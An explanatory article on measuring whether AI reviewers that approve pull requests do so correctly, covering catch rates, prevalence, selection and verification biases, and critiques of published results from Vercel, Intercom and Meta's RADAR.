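# Measuring whether AI reviewers approve the right pull requests

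## How AI reviewers came to approve code changes

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Most teams do this through pull requests, which are proposed sets of edits that colleagues can comment on, approve or send back (Meta calls them diffs). During 2026 a number of software teams began to let AI reviewers approve some pull requests with no human reviewer. An AI reviewer is a system based on a language model that reads a change and gives a verdict. The teams cite approval rates, revert rates and agreement with human reviewers as evidence that this is safe. All of those figures depend on which changes the AI receives, and teams tend to start it on the easy ones.

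GitHub, now the best-known host for shared code, introduced the pull request in 2008. In its 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI*, GitHub wrote that the merge button stayed disabled until at least one other developer had approved the change, and argued that developers would always make the final decision to merge. About a year later, it let administrators allow its own AI to give an approval that counts toward the required approvals.

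### One change from opening to release

Suppose an engineer at an online shop fixes how the checkout rounds prices and opens a pull request. A server builds the program with her edits and runs the automated tests, which is called continuous integration, or CI. Meanwhile, someone has to decide who will review the change. PyTorch's *Typical Pull Request Workflow* (2023), a guide for contributors to the widely used machine-learning library, says that a team member labels each request, checks that it is valid and assigns reviewers within two working days. If a test fails, the reviewer will probably ask for changes.

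Then the reviewers read the edits. They may notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for, such as a new rounding rule that is wrong for refunds, or a second file with the same calculation that the author forgot to change. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writes that code review serves both to find and fix problems before they ship and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. An evaluation of AI approvals measures only the first, and a team with a flawless AI reviewer could still end up with nobody who understands the checkout.

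Reviewers approve a pull request when they are satisfied with it. On GitHub, a repository can require a set number of approvals before a change can be merged. Each approval applies to one version of the change. PyTorch's developers rely on this in a tool that uses a language model to help approved pull requests through to the merge. They explain in *mergedog* (2026) that a maintainer who approves a request vouches for the files exactly as they are at that moment and for the text visible on the page, but not for the history behind them.

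Merging adds the edits to the main copy of the code. Other changes may have been merged since the tests last ran, so some teams use a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the newest main copy with the change applied. How merged code then reaches users varies by team. At Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, it reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a typical change behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the feature first, then users on the "latest" channel, then everyone else.

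If the rounding fix overcharges people, the shop has an incident, which is a failure that affects users or the running service. The engineer can fix the code with another change, switch off the flag, or revert her change by merging a new one that undoes it.

### From comments to approvals that count

Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, divides code review into feedback and sign-off. AI tools had been giving feedback for some time. When a tool only comments, its mistakes do fairly little harm, because a false alarm wastes the developer's time and the person who approves the change can still catch a missed bug. Once the tool's approval counts, code with a missed bug may be merged without anyone else reviewing it.

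On 1 September 2026, GitHub made it possible for Copilot, its AI assistant, to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment", an opinion on whether the pull request is ready. The assessment has no effect on merging. Administrators can also allow Copilot to submit a formal approval, which counts toward the required-approvals rule just as a colleague's does.

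Copilot's power to approve pull requests is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can forbid Copilot approvals everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to individual repositories. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Smith gives the example of a team that lets Copilot approve changes to documentation and test fixtures (the prepared data that tests run on) but reserves authentication and payment code for people. Under that rule, the rounding fix would go to a human. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. Smith adds that in late August GitHub lifted a limit of 300 files and 20,000 lines per review and extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from bots and from Copilot's own coding agent, so Copilot can now review code it wrote.

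Intercom, the web-hosting company Vercel and others had built their own approval systems before GitHub did. The September release mattered because it let teams turn on AI approval by changing a setting instead of building a system.

In a playbook for AI coding dated May 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced an open-source version of RADAR, the system Meta uses to land low-risk diffs automatically. By November it was in use under the name GreenLight, and InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that it approves pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. Because the method depends on trust in the author, the plan covered only maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question. PyTorch wanted to remove friction around "PRs that are already easy to review" without lowering its standard for merging. It also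 planned an AI linter that would check each change against a fixed list of questions, such as whether it adds a new public interface. PyTorch does not call this code review, because it does not replace human review.

The Claude Code team has handed more of the work to AI. Claude writes about 90 percent of the tool's code, and Wang says the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved and no rise in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change may meet the target without anyone else having read it. The share of changes that the team reverted fell between June and September.

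Several layers of checks stand in for the missing reader. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the edits without the first agent's working history. Once the request is open, CI must pass. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and those that pass the vote are ranked by severity. A security review runs separately, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. Last, a classifier sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two. Changes to some file paths always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier's output.

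On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Ship, a product with a similar division of labour. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), Claude can use it to review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* (Razzaq, 2026) describes its three agents: one looks for faults, one pushes repairs, and one, Claude Approvals, applies the policy. GitHub's branch rules still determine what merges.

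### Routing and review

An approval of this kind combines two decisions. The first, routing, is whether this type of change is safe enough for the AI to approve alone. The second, review, is whether the particular change is correct. The router may be a list of rules, a model, or both. It often uses a risk score, which is a prediction, made before review, of how likely the change is to cause harm.

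A change's risk level doesn't determine whether it is correct. A one-line edit to a help page is low-risk but may still send customers to the wrong phone number, while a rewrite of the payment code is high-risk and may be correct. A router that labels the help page edit low-risk has made no mistake, even if the phone number is wrong, because catching that error is the reviewer's job.

Some products keep the two conditions visibly separate. Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, approves a pull request only if it gets a clean review with a score of five out of five and its risk level is no higher than a maximum that the customer picks. In *Auto-approve PRs*, Greptile recommends the feature for low-risk changes only. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, combines more factors. Its approval agents use written policies, findings from AI review agents and risk thresholds to decide whether to approve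 a request or pass it to a person. According to Cursor's documentation, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *Approval Agents* (2026), the agents "do not replace a full code review".

In other systems, such as Claude Approvals, a risk label alone can be enough for approval. Razzaq reports that the rules in its policy file can use facts about the pull request and a classifier's answers, but not CI results, and that a rule might require two people for billing code and one for test fixtures. A team can therefore write a rule that approves a pull request based only on a file path or a classifier's label, even though a low-risk label does not establish that the code does what its author intended. The team then relies on whatever other checks its branch rules require to assess correctness.

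The choice of low-risk changes also affects every later figure. At the software company Ona, Stark and his colleagues spent two weeks looking for pull requests that their AI had reviewed and that the human reviewer had approved without adding anything. These were consistently small changes that passed their tests and touched neither sensitive areas nor infrastructure. Ona turned this pattern into a policy and automated the low-risk label so that engineers could not apply it to their own work. This is a sensible way to find changes that need no second reader, but it also means that the AI, by design, handles the kind of change that people were already approving without comment.

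### The basic measures

To judge an AI reviewer, a team needs to know which changes were bad. A bad change is one that nobody should have merged as it stood, by a definition the team fixes before it looks at any results. Choosing that definition takes some thought. Yang (2026), in *AI Agents*, wrote guidance for Claude after it had been too aggressive when reviewing PyTorch code. The awkward cases he singles out are a problem that was in the code before the change, a suspected fault that may never occur in practice, and a real fault with very low stakes.

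Given a definition, every verdict falls into one of four cells. In a hypothetical example, an AI reviewer gives a verdict on each of 1,000 changes, 100 of which are bad.

| | AI approves | AI declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad changes | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

The 30 bad changes that the AI approved are its wrong approvals. The important measures are ratios of the numbers in this table, and most confusion about them comes from dividing by the wrong total.

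| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | share of changes that the AI approves | 885 of 1,000, or 88.5% |
| Prevalence | share of bad changes among those that reach the reviewer | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | share of bad changes that the reviewer declines | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Pass rate (specificity) | share of good changes that the reviewer approves | 855 of 900, or 95% |
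| Wrong-approval share | share of the AI's approvals that are wrong | 30 of 885, or 3.4% |

The 30 bad changes this reviewer approved made up 30 percent of the bad changes it saw but 3.4 percent of its approvals, so the same errors can sound alarming or negligible. The 3.4 percent figure is useful for deciding whether to trust an approval. Anyone judging how well the reviewer spots faults, or planning to give it harder work, needs the catch rate, which is the share of bad changes it rejects.

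A bad change counts as caught here if the AI reviewer declines it. A decline normally sends the change to a person, who may approve it anyway, so a catch rate of 70 percent does not mean that 70 percent of the bad changes stayed out of the product. Declines also create work for people, who must now read 115 changes, including 45 that were fine.

The table also shows what happens when a risk label alone triggers approval. Suppose a router labels 500 changes low-risk, five of them are bad, and the system approves all 500. The wrong-approval share is 1 percent, better than in the example above. But the catch rate within that group is zero and the pass rate is 100 percent, the same as for a reviewer that approved every change without opening the files. The wrong-approval share equals the prevalence of bad changes in the group, so it depends only on which changes the router labeled low-risk.

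Approval rates need one more precaution, because the total underneath them can be any of three. Imagine a team that opens 1,000 changes in a month. Its AI reviewer looks at 800 of them, the router labels 500 of those low-risk, and the AI approves 450, all from the low-risk group. The team can report that the AI approves

- 45 percent of all changes,
- 56 percent of the changes it looked at, or
- 90 percent of the changes labelled low-risk.

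The 45 percent shows how much human reviewing the AI might replace, while the 90 percent shows how often it objects to a change that the router has already judged safe. At Rewind, another software company with such a system, the first two totals are the same and the third is much smaller, because the AI looks at every pull request but is the only reviewer for a bounded low-risk set, according to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* uses all the pull requests in one repository as the denominator, more than 400 a week on average. An agent reviews and merges 58 percent of them without a human reviewer.

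The numerator can also vary. Vercel counts merges with no human reviewer, whereas in a repository that requires two approvals, Copilot may give one and a colleague the other, so Copilot replaces only one human reviewer. A pull request can also receive more than one verdict. Copilot's approval lapses when the author pushes new commits, and in Claude Ship a repair by one agent can trigger another review. A change may be declined, fixed and approved in one afternoon. If the team counts only the last verdict, its approval rate will be higher than if it counts the first, and the data will omit the bad version that the reviewer caught.

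## Why an approval rate says little about accuracy

An AI reviewer approves some good changes and some bad ones, and its approval rate lumps them together. The reviewer approves good changes at its pass rate. Bad changes get through when it fails to catch them. Weighting each group by its share of the queue gives

approval rate = (1 − prevalence) × pass rate + prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

The second term is the wrong approvals. Dividing it by the total gives the share of approvals that are wrong:

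wrong-approval share = prevalence × (1 − catch rate) ÷ approval rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same approval formula for language models that grade other models' answers. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive result, so its "sensitivity" is the pass rate and its "specificity" is the catch rate.

A team can read the approval rate off a dashboard, but it usually doesn't know the three quantities on the right of the formula, and very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Suppose 10 percent of the changes in a queue are bad and an AI approves 87.5 percent of all changes. It might catch every bad change and approve about 97 percent of the good ones. It might catch no bad changes and approve about 86 percent of the good ones. Or it might ignore the code and decline one change in eight at random. A team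 that knew both the approval rate and the prevalence still couldn't tell which of these reviewers it had.

### A useless reviewer with better figures

Reviewer A approves every change it receives. Its router sends it only easy changes, 0.5 percent of which are bad. Reviewer B declines 80 percent of bad changes and approves 95 percent of good ones, but it works on a harder queue, where 10 percent of changes are bad. Of every 1,000 changes B receives, it approves 855 of the 900 good ones and 20 of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 875 approvals. It declines the other 80 bad changes, so 935 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct.

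| Reviewer and queue | Approval rate | Correct verdicts | Wrong-approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on the easy queue (0.5% bad) | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| B on the hard queue (10% bad) | 87.5% | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| B on the easy queue | 94.6% | 94.9% | 0.1% |
| A on the hard queue | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The two teams would report the figures in the first two rows. A looks better in every column, but a script that approved every pull request would do equally well.

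Of the 20,000 changes in the easy queue, 100 are bad. A approves all 100 and B approves 20. B's wrong-approval share drops from 2.3 percent to about 0.1 percent on this queue, although B has not improved. On the hard queue, A's wrong-approval share rises to 10 percent, which is the share of changes in that queue that are bad.

Even when both reviewers work on the easy queue, A gives more correct verdicts, 99.5 percent against 94.9. B declines 995 good changes there in order to catch 80 bad ones, and each needless decline lowers its percentage as much as a wrong approval would. A team might reasonably decide that sending 12 good changes to a person for each bad one caught is too much work for help pages. It would have to weigh the effort of a review against the harm from a bad help page, and the percentage of correct verdicts measures neither. Agreement with human reviewers has the same weakness.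 If people approve 99.5 percent of easy changes, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with them 99.5 percent of the time.

Something close to reviewer A has existed in practice. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality gate on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 generated conversations, the gate failed none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. An AI judge also scored the conversations, and in a set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. But nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

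An approval rate below 100 percent would not have ruled this out. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the same gate failed 121, or 32 percent, and the chatbot had returned no response in any of them. The gate passed all 144 conversations that had a response and a complaint from the judge. An AI code reviewer that declined only changes with failing tests would look selective in the same way, but it would catch nothing that the tests had not already caught.

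If a team knows a reviewer's catch rate and pass rate, it can run the approval formula backwards to estimate the prevalence:

prevalence = (pass rate − approval rate) ÷ (pass rate + catch rate − 1)

For B on the hard queue this is 0.075 divided by 0.75, which gives the correct 10 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For reviewer A the estimator gives zero divided by zero, because A's verdicts contain no information about the changes. With no failures reported, Zhang and colleagues likewise could not recover the true defect rate using the correction.

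### Three selections before the figure

A team's published figure comes after three selections. Routing determines which changes the AI may approve. The AI's verdicts determine which of those merge without a person. Then a person or an event, such as an incident, determines which approvals get a second look.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's RADAR makes all three. RADAR uses a risk score to exclude riskier diffs. The AI reviewer accepts a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit belongs to a category that Meta counts as safe. Diffs written by people can then land before a human reviews them, and RADAR waives that review for diffs that meet stricter criteria.

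Routing alone can produce a large difference in outcomes. Meta's engineers give the example of a risk score that flags 10 percent of diffs and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would contain the remaining 40 percent, so the flagged diffs would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, even if nobody reviewed either group.

Researchers in medicine, lending and criminal justice described similar problems long before AI began approving code. Spectrum bias concerns routing, the selective labels problem concerns verdicts, and verification bias concerns later checks.

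### Spectrum bias: error rates depend on the queue

When we hypothetically moved B to the easy queue, we assumed its catch rate and pass rate would stay the same. Lee and colleagues also hold the judge's error rates fixed when they extend their analysis to datasets with different shares of correct answers. This assumption is plausible if the bad items in both datasets are equally hard to spot.

In medicine, how accurate a test appears often depends on which patients it is tried on. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) reports that one reason many diagnostic tests turned out to be worthless after an optimistic start was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and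 Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test. It would seem to perform better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most pregnant women at the clinic are well past the early stage at which a test might miss a pregnancy.

They also work through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97 percent of infections and clears 97 percent of the uninfected. In a study of the general population, it detects 72 percent of infections and clears 92 percent of the uninfected. If a family doctor uses the test on patients of whom 10 percent are infected, a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection by the first study's rates, but 50 percent by the second's. Both calculations use the right prevalence, so correcting for prevalence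 alone is not enough.

The same thing could happen to reviewer B. Many of the bad changes in its hard queue may be easy to spot, such as a payment function that mishandles an empty basket. The bad changes in the easy queue have already passed a router that screens for signs of danger, so their faults may be harder to spot, such as a wrong phone number on a help page. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. If B's catch rate fell to 40 percent on the easy queue and its pass rate rose to 98 percent, its wrong-approval share there would be 0.3 percent, three times the earlier estimate. Its approval rate would rise to 97.8 percent, although it would catch half as many bad changes.

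The medical pattern may not apply to code review, though. It comes partly from diseases that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. Patients near the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify. Software faults have no single scale like this, and a severe fault can be harder to spot than a trivial one. Small changes are also easier to read in full, so an AI might catch a larger share of the faults in them. A team can't tell from the medical literature whether its reviewer does better or worse on easy changes, so it has to measure the catch rate on each kind of change.

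### Selective labels: missing outcomes

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied decisions that determine which outcomes can be observed. In their main example, bail, the court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them; if the judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. The cases with known outcomes are therefore the ones that judges considered safe enough to release, and they are not a fair sample for testing an algorithm.

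D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. The company could easily check an AI that was stricter than its loan officers, because the officers had granted the disputed loans and the company had the repayment records. An AI that would have lent to people the officers refused was harder to check. The company could find those cases by rerunning the AI on old applications, but it had no repayment records for loans it never made.

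A team might rerun its AI on 1,000 past code changes that people had already approved or declined. Say the AI would approve 900 of them, including 40 that people declined. If the outcomes of those 40 were unknown, as they are for refused loans, anywhere from none to all of them might be wrong approvals. The share of wrong approvals would then be uncertain by 40 in 900, or 4.4 percentage points, even if the team knew for certain which of the other 860 were wrong.

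Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases more people, so more outcomes are known. The algorithm refuses some of the defendants the lenient judge released, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare the algorithm's failures with the stricter judge's. This requires the two judges to see similar cases. Code reviewers often see different kinds of changes, because teams send database changes to the database expert, so a reviewer who seems lenient may just be getting simpler changes.

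Decision-makers may also act on information that no file records. Kleinberg and others faced this difficulty when they compared an algorithm with bail judges in 2018, since a judge sees the defendant in court. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), researchers in such cases can still find only a range of possible answers unless they make further assumptions. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

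A router that follows written rules is easier to study than a judge, because its inputs are recorded. But if a rule lets only people approve authentication code, the AI's approvals will include none of it, and reweighting them can't show how well the AI would do on that code.

Code review also has an advantage over bail and lending because a team can have someone read a declined change, whereas no one can find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Reading the 40 disputed changes would take perhaps a few days of an engineer's time. Their later outcomes are a poorer guide, because authors usually fix a declined change before it merges, so the merged version differs from the one the AI would have approved.

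In code review, unlike in lending, outcomes can be missing for approved changes as well as for declined ones. A lender knows whether a borrower repaid, but a team that merges a change and hears nothing more doesn't know whether the change was good or has a fault nobody has found yet.

### Verification bias: checks that depend on the verdict

Doctors often check a positive test result with a biopsy or scan but leave a negative one unchecked. If researchers then calculate the test's accuracy only from the patients who had the biopsy or scan, their estimate has partial verification bias. Begg and Greenes analyzed this bias and published a correction for it in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains the bias and the correction with examples from medical research.

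AI approval systems produce this pattern by default. A person reads each change the AI declines, but usually nobody reads the ones it approves. For example, suppose reviewer B receives 10,000 changes from its hard queue. It declines 1,250, of which 800 are bad, and approves 8,750, of which 200 are bad. People examine every declined change and 175 of the approved ones, a random 2 percent. On average, four of those 175 will be bad.

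| Measure for reviewer B | All 10,000 changes | Checked changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 99.5% |
| Pass rate | 95% | 27.5% |
| Wrong-approval share | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The checked changes include all 800 bad changes that B caught but only four of the 200 it missed, so its catch rate appears nearly perfect. Its pass rate appears terrible because the checked changes include every good change it rejected but only a small share of those it approved. The wrong-approval share comes out right because it depends only on approvals, and people chose which of those to check at random. De Groot and colleagues explain that a medical test's predictive values likewise stay unbiased when the decision to verify depends only on the test result.

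The Begg and Greenes correction extends what people found in the checked changes to the unchecked ones. Four of the 175 checked changes were bad, or 2.3 percent, which implies about 200 bad changes among the 8,750 approvals. Adding the 800 that B caught gives 1,000 bad changes in all and the true catch rate of 80 percent. But the estimate is sensitive to chance. If the 175 had included eight bad changes instead of four, the estimated catch rate would have been 67 percent.

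The correction assumes that teams choose which approvals to check at random, but they often don't. If they recheck only approvals that preceded an incident, their estimate of the wrong-approval share will be too high. If a busy engineer checks the approvals that are quickest to read, the estimate may be too low. In either case, the correction carries the error into the catch rate.

A similar problem arises when people check every case but use different methods. In a study of a test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result were to have an X-ray, while those with a negative result were to get a telephone follow-up after seven to ten days. The researchers treated the two as equivalent. Some patients with negative results had X-rays anyway, against protocol, so de Groot and colleagues could estimate what X-rays for everyone would have found. They estimated that a negative result was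 less reliable than the original study reported and fell short of the 97 percent that doctors wanted before ruling out a fracture. A team that has people read the declined changes, but counts an approval as correct if nobody reverts it, is likewise using a weaker check for approvals, much like the telephone follow-up.

Checks are missing in medicine for different reasons than in code review. Doctors may have ethical reasons not to do a risky procedure on someone who is probably healthy. Reading an approved change harms nobody and takes only time, so a team can choose approvals at random and check them properly. But a second engineer's opinion is less conclusive than most biopsies, and knowing that the AI approved the change may also influence it. Ransohoff and Feinstein found that problem in medicine too, where a test can appear better than it is if the reading of the test and the true diagnosis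 are not established independently.

### Judging the system and judging the reviewer

A team might reply that this doesn't matter as long as few bad changes get through. If only 0.5 percent of the approvals are wrong, the team has met that goal, and its customers don't care whether the router or the reviewer is responsible.

If the team has properly checked a random sample of approvals, the share that were wrong is a fair measure of how the whole system (the router, the AI reviewer and the tests together) performs on the current mix of changes. A team that is satisfied with that mix and that error rate can carry on without knowing the AI's catch rate.

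To decide whether the AI is worth paying for, the team needs to compare the wrong-approval share with the prevalence in the same queue. For reviewer A both are 0.5 percent, so the team could cancel the AI and let the router approve changes directly, with the same result. For reviewer B on the easy queue, the wrong-approval share is about a fifth of the prevalence. A team that knows only the wrong-approval share can't tell which of these reviewers it has.

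The difference matters more when the team gives the AI more to do. Suppose the team has been sending the AI 20,000 easy changes a year and now adds 5,000 hard ones. With A, wrong approvals rise from 100 a year to 600, or from 0.5 to 2.4 percent of all approvals. With B, they rise from 20 to 120, or to 0.5 percent of approvals, the same share A had on easy changes alone. The team could not have predicted this from A's record on the easy queue, however many approvals it contained. To compare the two reviewers before giving them harder changes, the team would need to measure each on both kinds of change and apply the results to the same mix of easy and hard changes.

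The mix can also change without anyone deciding to widen it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the diffs eligible for RADAR may shift in complexity or test coverage over time. Developers may also learn to split a large change into several small ones that a router will label low-risk. If such shifts doubled the share of bad changes in the easy queue, reviewer A's approval rate would still be 100 percent.

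## What companies' published figures show

To learn what an AI approver adds, a team has to compare similar changes that had different approvers. Vercel's published results come closest to this. Intercom and Meta compared groups of changes that differ in much more than who approved them, and Rewind measured agreement only on changes its AI had approved. Several other teams published a number without a comparison.

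### Low-risk changes with and without a human reviewer

Vercel began its trial because human review in its largest repository seemed to achieve little. People had approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment and had approved 18 percent in under five minutes. Vercel's router is a language model that reads the title, description and edits of each pull request and labels it high-risk or low-risk. Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high-risk. Styling, tests, documentation, refactors and features behind a switched-off flag count as low-risk, as does anything in which the model finds no evidence of risk. Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always high-risk, and changes to certain protected paths always need human review. An agent then approves the pull requests labeled low-risk.

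Vercel calls this review, but its account describes no step that checks whether a low-risk change works. The system resembles the hypothetical router that approved all 500 of its low-risk changes without reading them. Vercel's results are therefore evidence about whether people need to review low-risk changes, but they don't measure how well an AI spots faults.

The model marks 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of data-integrity changes as high-risk. About one security change in twelve gets the low-risk label and can merge without a reviewer unless a fixed rule blocks it.

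During the trial, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. Another 513 had a human reviewer, and Vercel reverted two. Because there were so few reverts, the confidence intervals matter more than the observed rates. Each interval is the range of underlying revert rates that fit the counts reasonably well. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula, which Vercel also used.

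| Low-risk pull requests | Reverts | Revert rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 of 671 | 0% | 0 to 0.57% |
| Human review | 2 of 513 | 0.39% | 0.11 to 1.41% |

Vercel was right to use low-risk changes as the comparison group, because nearly all of the drop in its revert rate came from sorting changes by risk. The repository's revert rate before the trial was 1.7 percent, but Vercel reverted only two of its 1,184 low-risk changes, or 0.17 percent, counting both reviewed and unreviewed changes. Measured against the earlier rate, the AI would have appeared to prevent about 11 reverts in 671 changes.

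Vercel correctly concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference". If review had no effect on reverts, both reverts would land in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time. An approximate 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.4 percentage points fewer reverts without review to 0.25 points more. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in reverts, but a trial of this size could easily miss an extra 2.5 per 1,000 changes, which would more than double the revert rate for low-risk changes.

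Vercel let engineers request review on any pull request, and they did so for 43 percent of the low-risk ones. Engineers are more likely to ask when they are unsure about a change, so the reviewed group may contain harder changes, which would make skipping review look safer than it is. This bias may be small, since Vercel reports that some teams like review for collaboration and sharing knowledge, and 70 percent of the voluntary reviews contained no comments. Its size can't be calculated from the published counts. Choosing at random which low-risk changes got reviewed would have removed the bias.

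Vercel also reports that human reviewers requested changes on 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests. If that percentage has the same denominator as the 0.2 percent revert rate listed beside it, it comes to about 11 of the 1,184. All 11 would presumably be among the 513 that had a reviewer, or about 2 percent of that group. At the same rate, reviewers would have requested changes on about 14 of the 671 that nobody reviewed. Vercel reverted none of the 671. Some of the 14 objections might have been about matters of taste, and others about real faults too minor to revert.

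Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate or rollback rate reached three times its usual level, or if a team turned against the idea. Setting such rules in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. The revert rule was loose, though. Its limit was 5.1 percent, so if it applied to the unreviewed changes alone, Vercel could have reverted 34 of the 671 and continued the trial. A second, much stricter test required the top of the confidence interval to stay below 1 percent, and two reverts among the 671 would have raised it above that limit.

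Vercel reports that 58 percent of all the repository's pull requests merge without a human reviewer, which is hard to reconcile with its trial results. In the trial, only 57 percent of low-risk pull requests skipped human review, and high-risk ones always need it, so the share of all pull requests that skipped it must have been below 57 percent. The 58 percent may come from a later period. Anyone who wants to use it as a benchmark would need to ask Vercel which weeks and pull requests it covers.

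### AI authors and AI approvers

Intercom also published its results in April 2026. Besides sorting changes, its AI uses separate agents to check whether the edits match their stated purpose, trace how the code will run, and look for logical errors and safety problems. When Intercom tried the system on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line wording change as incorrect. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Most routers would classify such a change as trivial. However, this is a single example, and Intercom does not report how many known faults the system caught and missed in the same test.

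At Intercom, the AI approves 19.2 percent of all pull requests and evaluates 60 percent, so it approves about 32 percent of those it evaluates. It refuses large changes and asks the author to break them up. Intercom sees this as a safety feature, since small changes are easier to test and to undo. Splitting changes can also raise the approval rate and lower the revert rate without any change to the code. If an author splits a refused change into four small ones and the AI approves them all, the same code produces four approvals instead of one refusal. If that code contains one serious fault, the team reverts one change out of four instead of one out of one.

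Intercom's most striking safety figures compare AI-written code with code written by people. On the backend, the company reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes and 5.39 percent of human-written ones. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22 and 2.00 percent. Intercom introduces these figures as a broader look at AI-written code, beyond the approval system, but in the next paragraph it describes that code as "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline".

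Agents drive over 93 percent of Intercom's pull requests, and the AI reviewer approves 19.2 percent of all pull requests. Assuming that both percentages cover the same period and that "agent-driven" and "AI-authored" mean much the same thing, people would have approved about four in five of the agents' changes even if every AI approval went to an agent's change. The low revert rate for AI-written code would then mostly reflect changes that people approved.

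The human-written changes are also a poor comparison group. They are now less than 7 percent of the total, and the work that Intercom's engineers still do by hand is probably unusual. It may include emergency fixes and problems the agents could not solve. For readers to compare AI and human approvers, Intercom would have to publish revert rates for AI-approved and human-approved changes with the same kind of author and similar size and risk.

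There is much less direct evidence on AI approvals. In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, Intercom reverted none of those the AI approved. But at a true revert rate of 0.53 percent, the figure for AI-written backend code in general, 100 changes would contain no reverts 59 percent of the time. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, Intercom merged 497 more changes that Claude wrote and the AI approved. Intercom gives no separate revert count for these changes, but even if it reverted none, the confidence interval for their revert rate would reach 0.8 percent.

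Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. This shows that human approval doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how people compare with AI reviewers, because people approved every change at the time. If people approved 10,000 changes and five caused outages, 500 approvals by an equally fallible AI reviewer would lead to an average of 0.25 outages, and the most likely result would be none.

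In a similar case from Vercel's trial, the only rollback connected to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, so the router correctly sent it to a human reviewer, who missed the problem and approved it. But every high-risk change at Vercel needs a person's approval, so any incident caused by one will involve a change that a person approved.

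### How much of RADAR's record comes from routing

Meta has published the largest record. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of their 2026 paper and landed 331,720. Reverts were a third as frequent as among non-RADAR diffs, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. The paper's significance tests confirm that these differences are not due to chance, but they can't show whether the differences come from good reviewing or from RADAR receiving less risky diffs.

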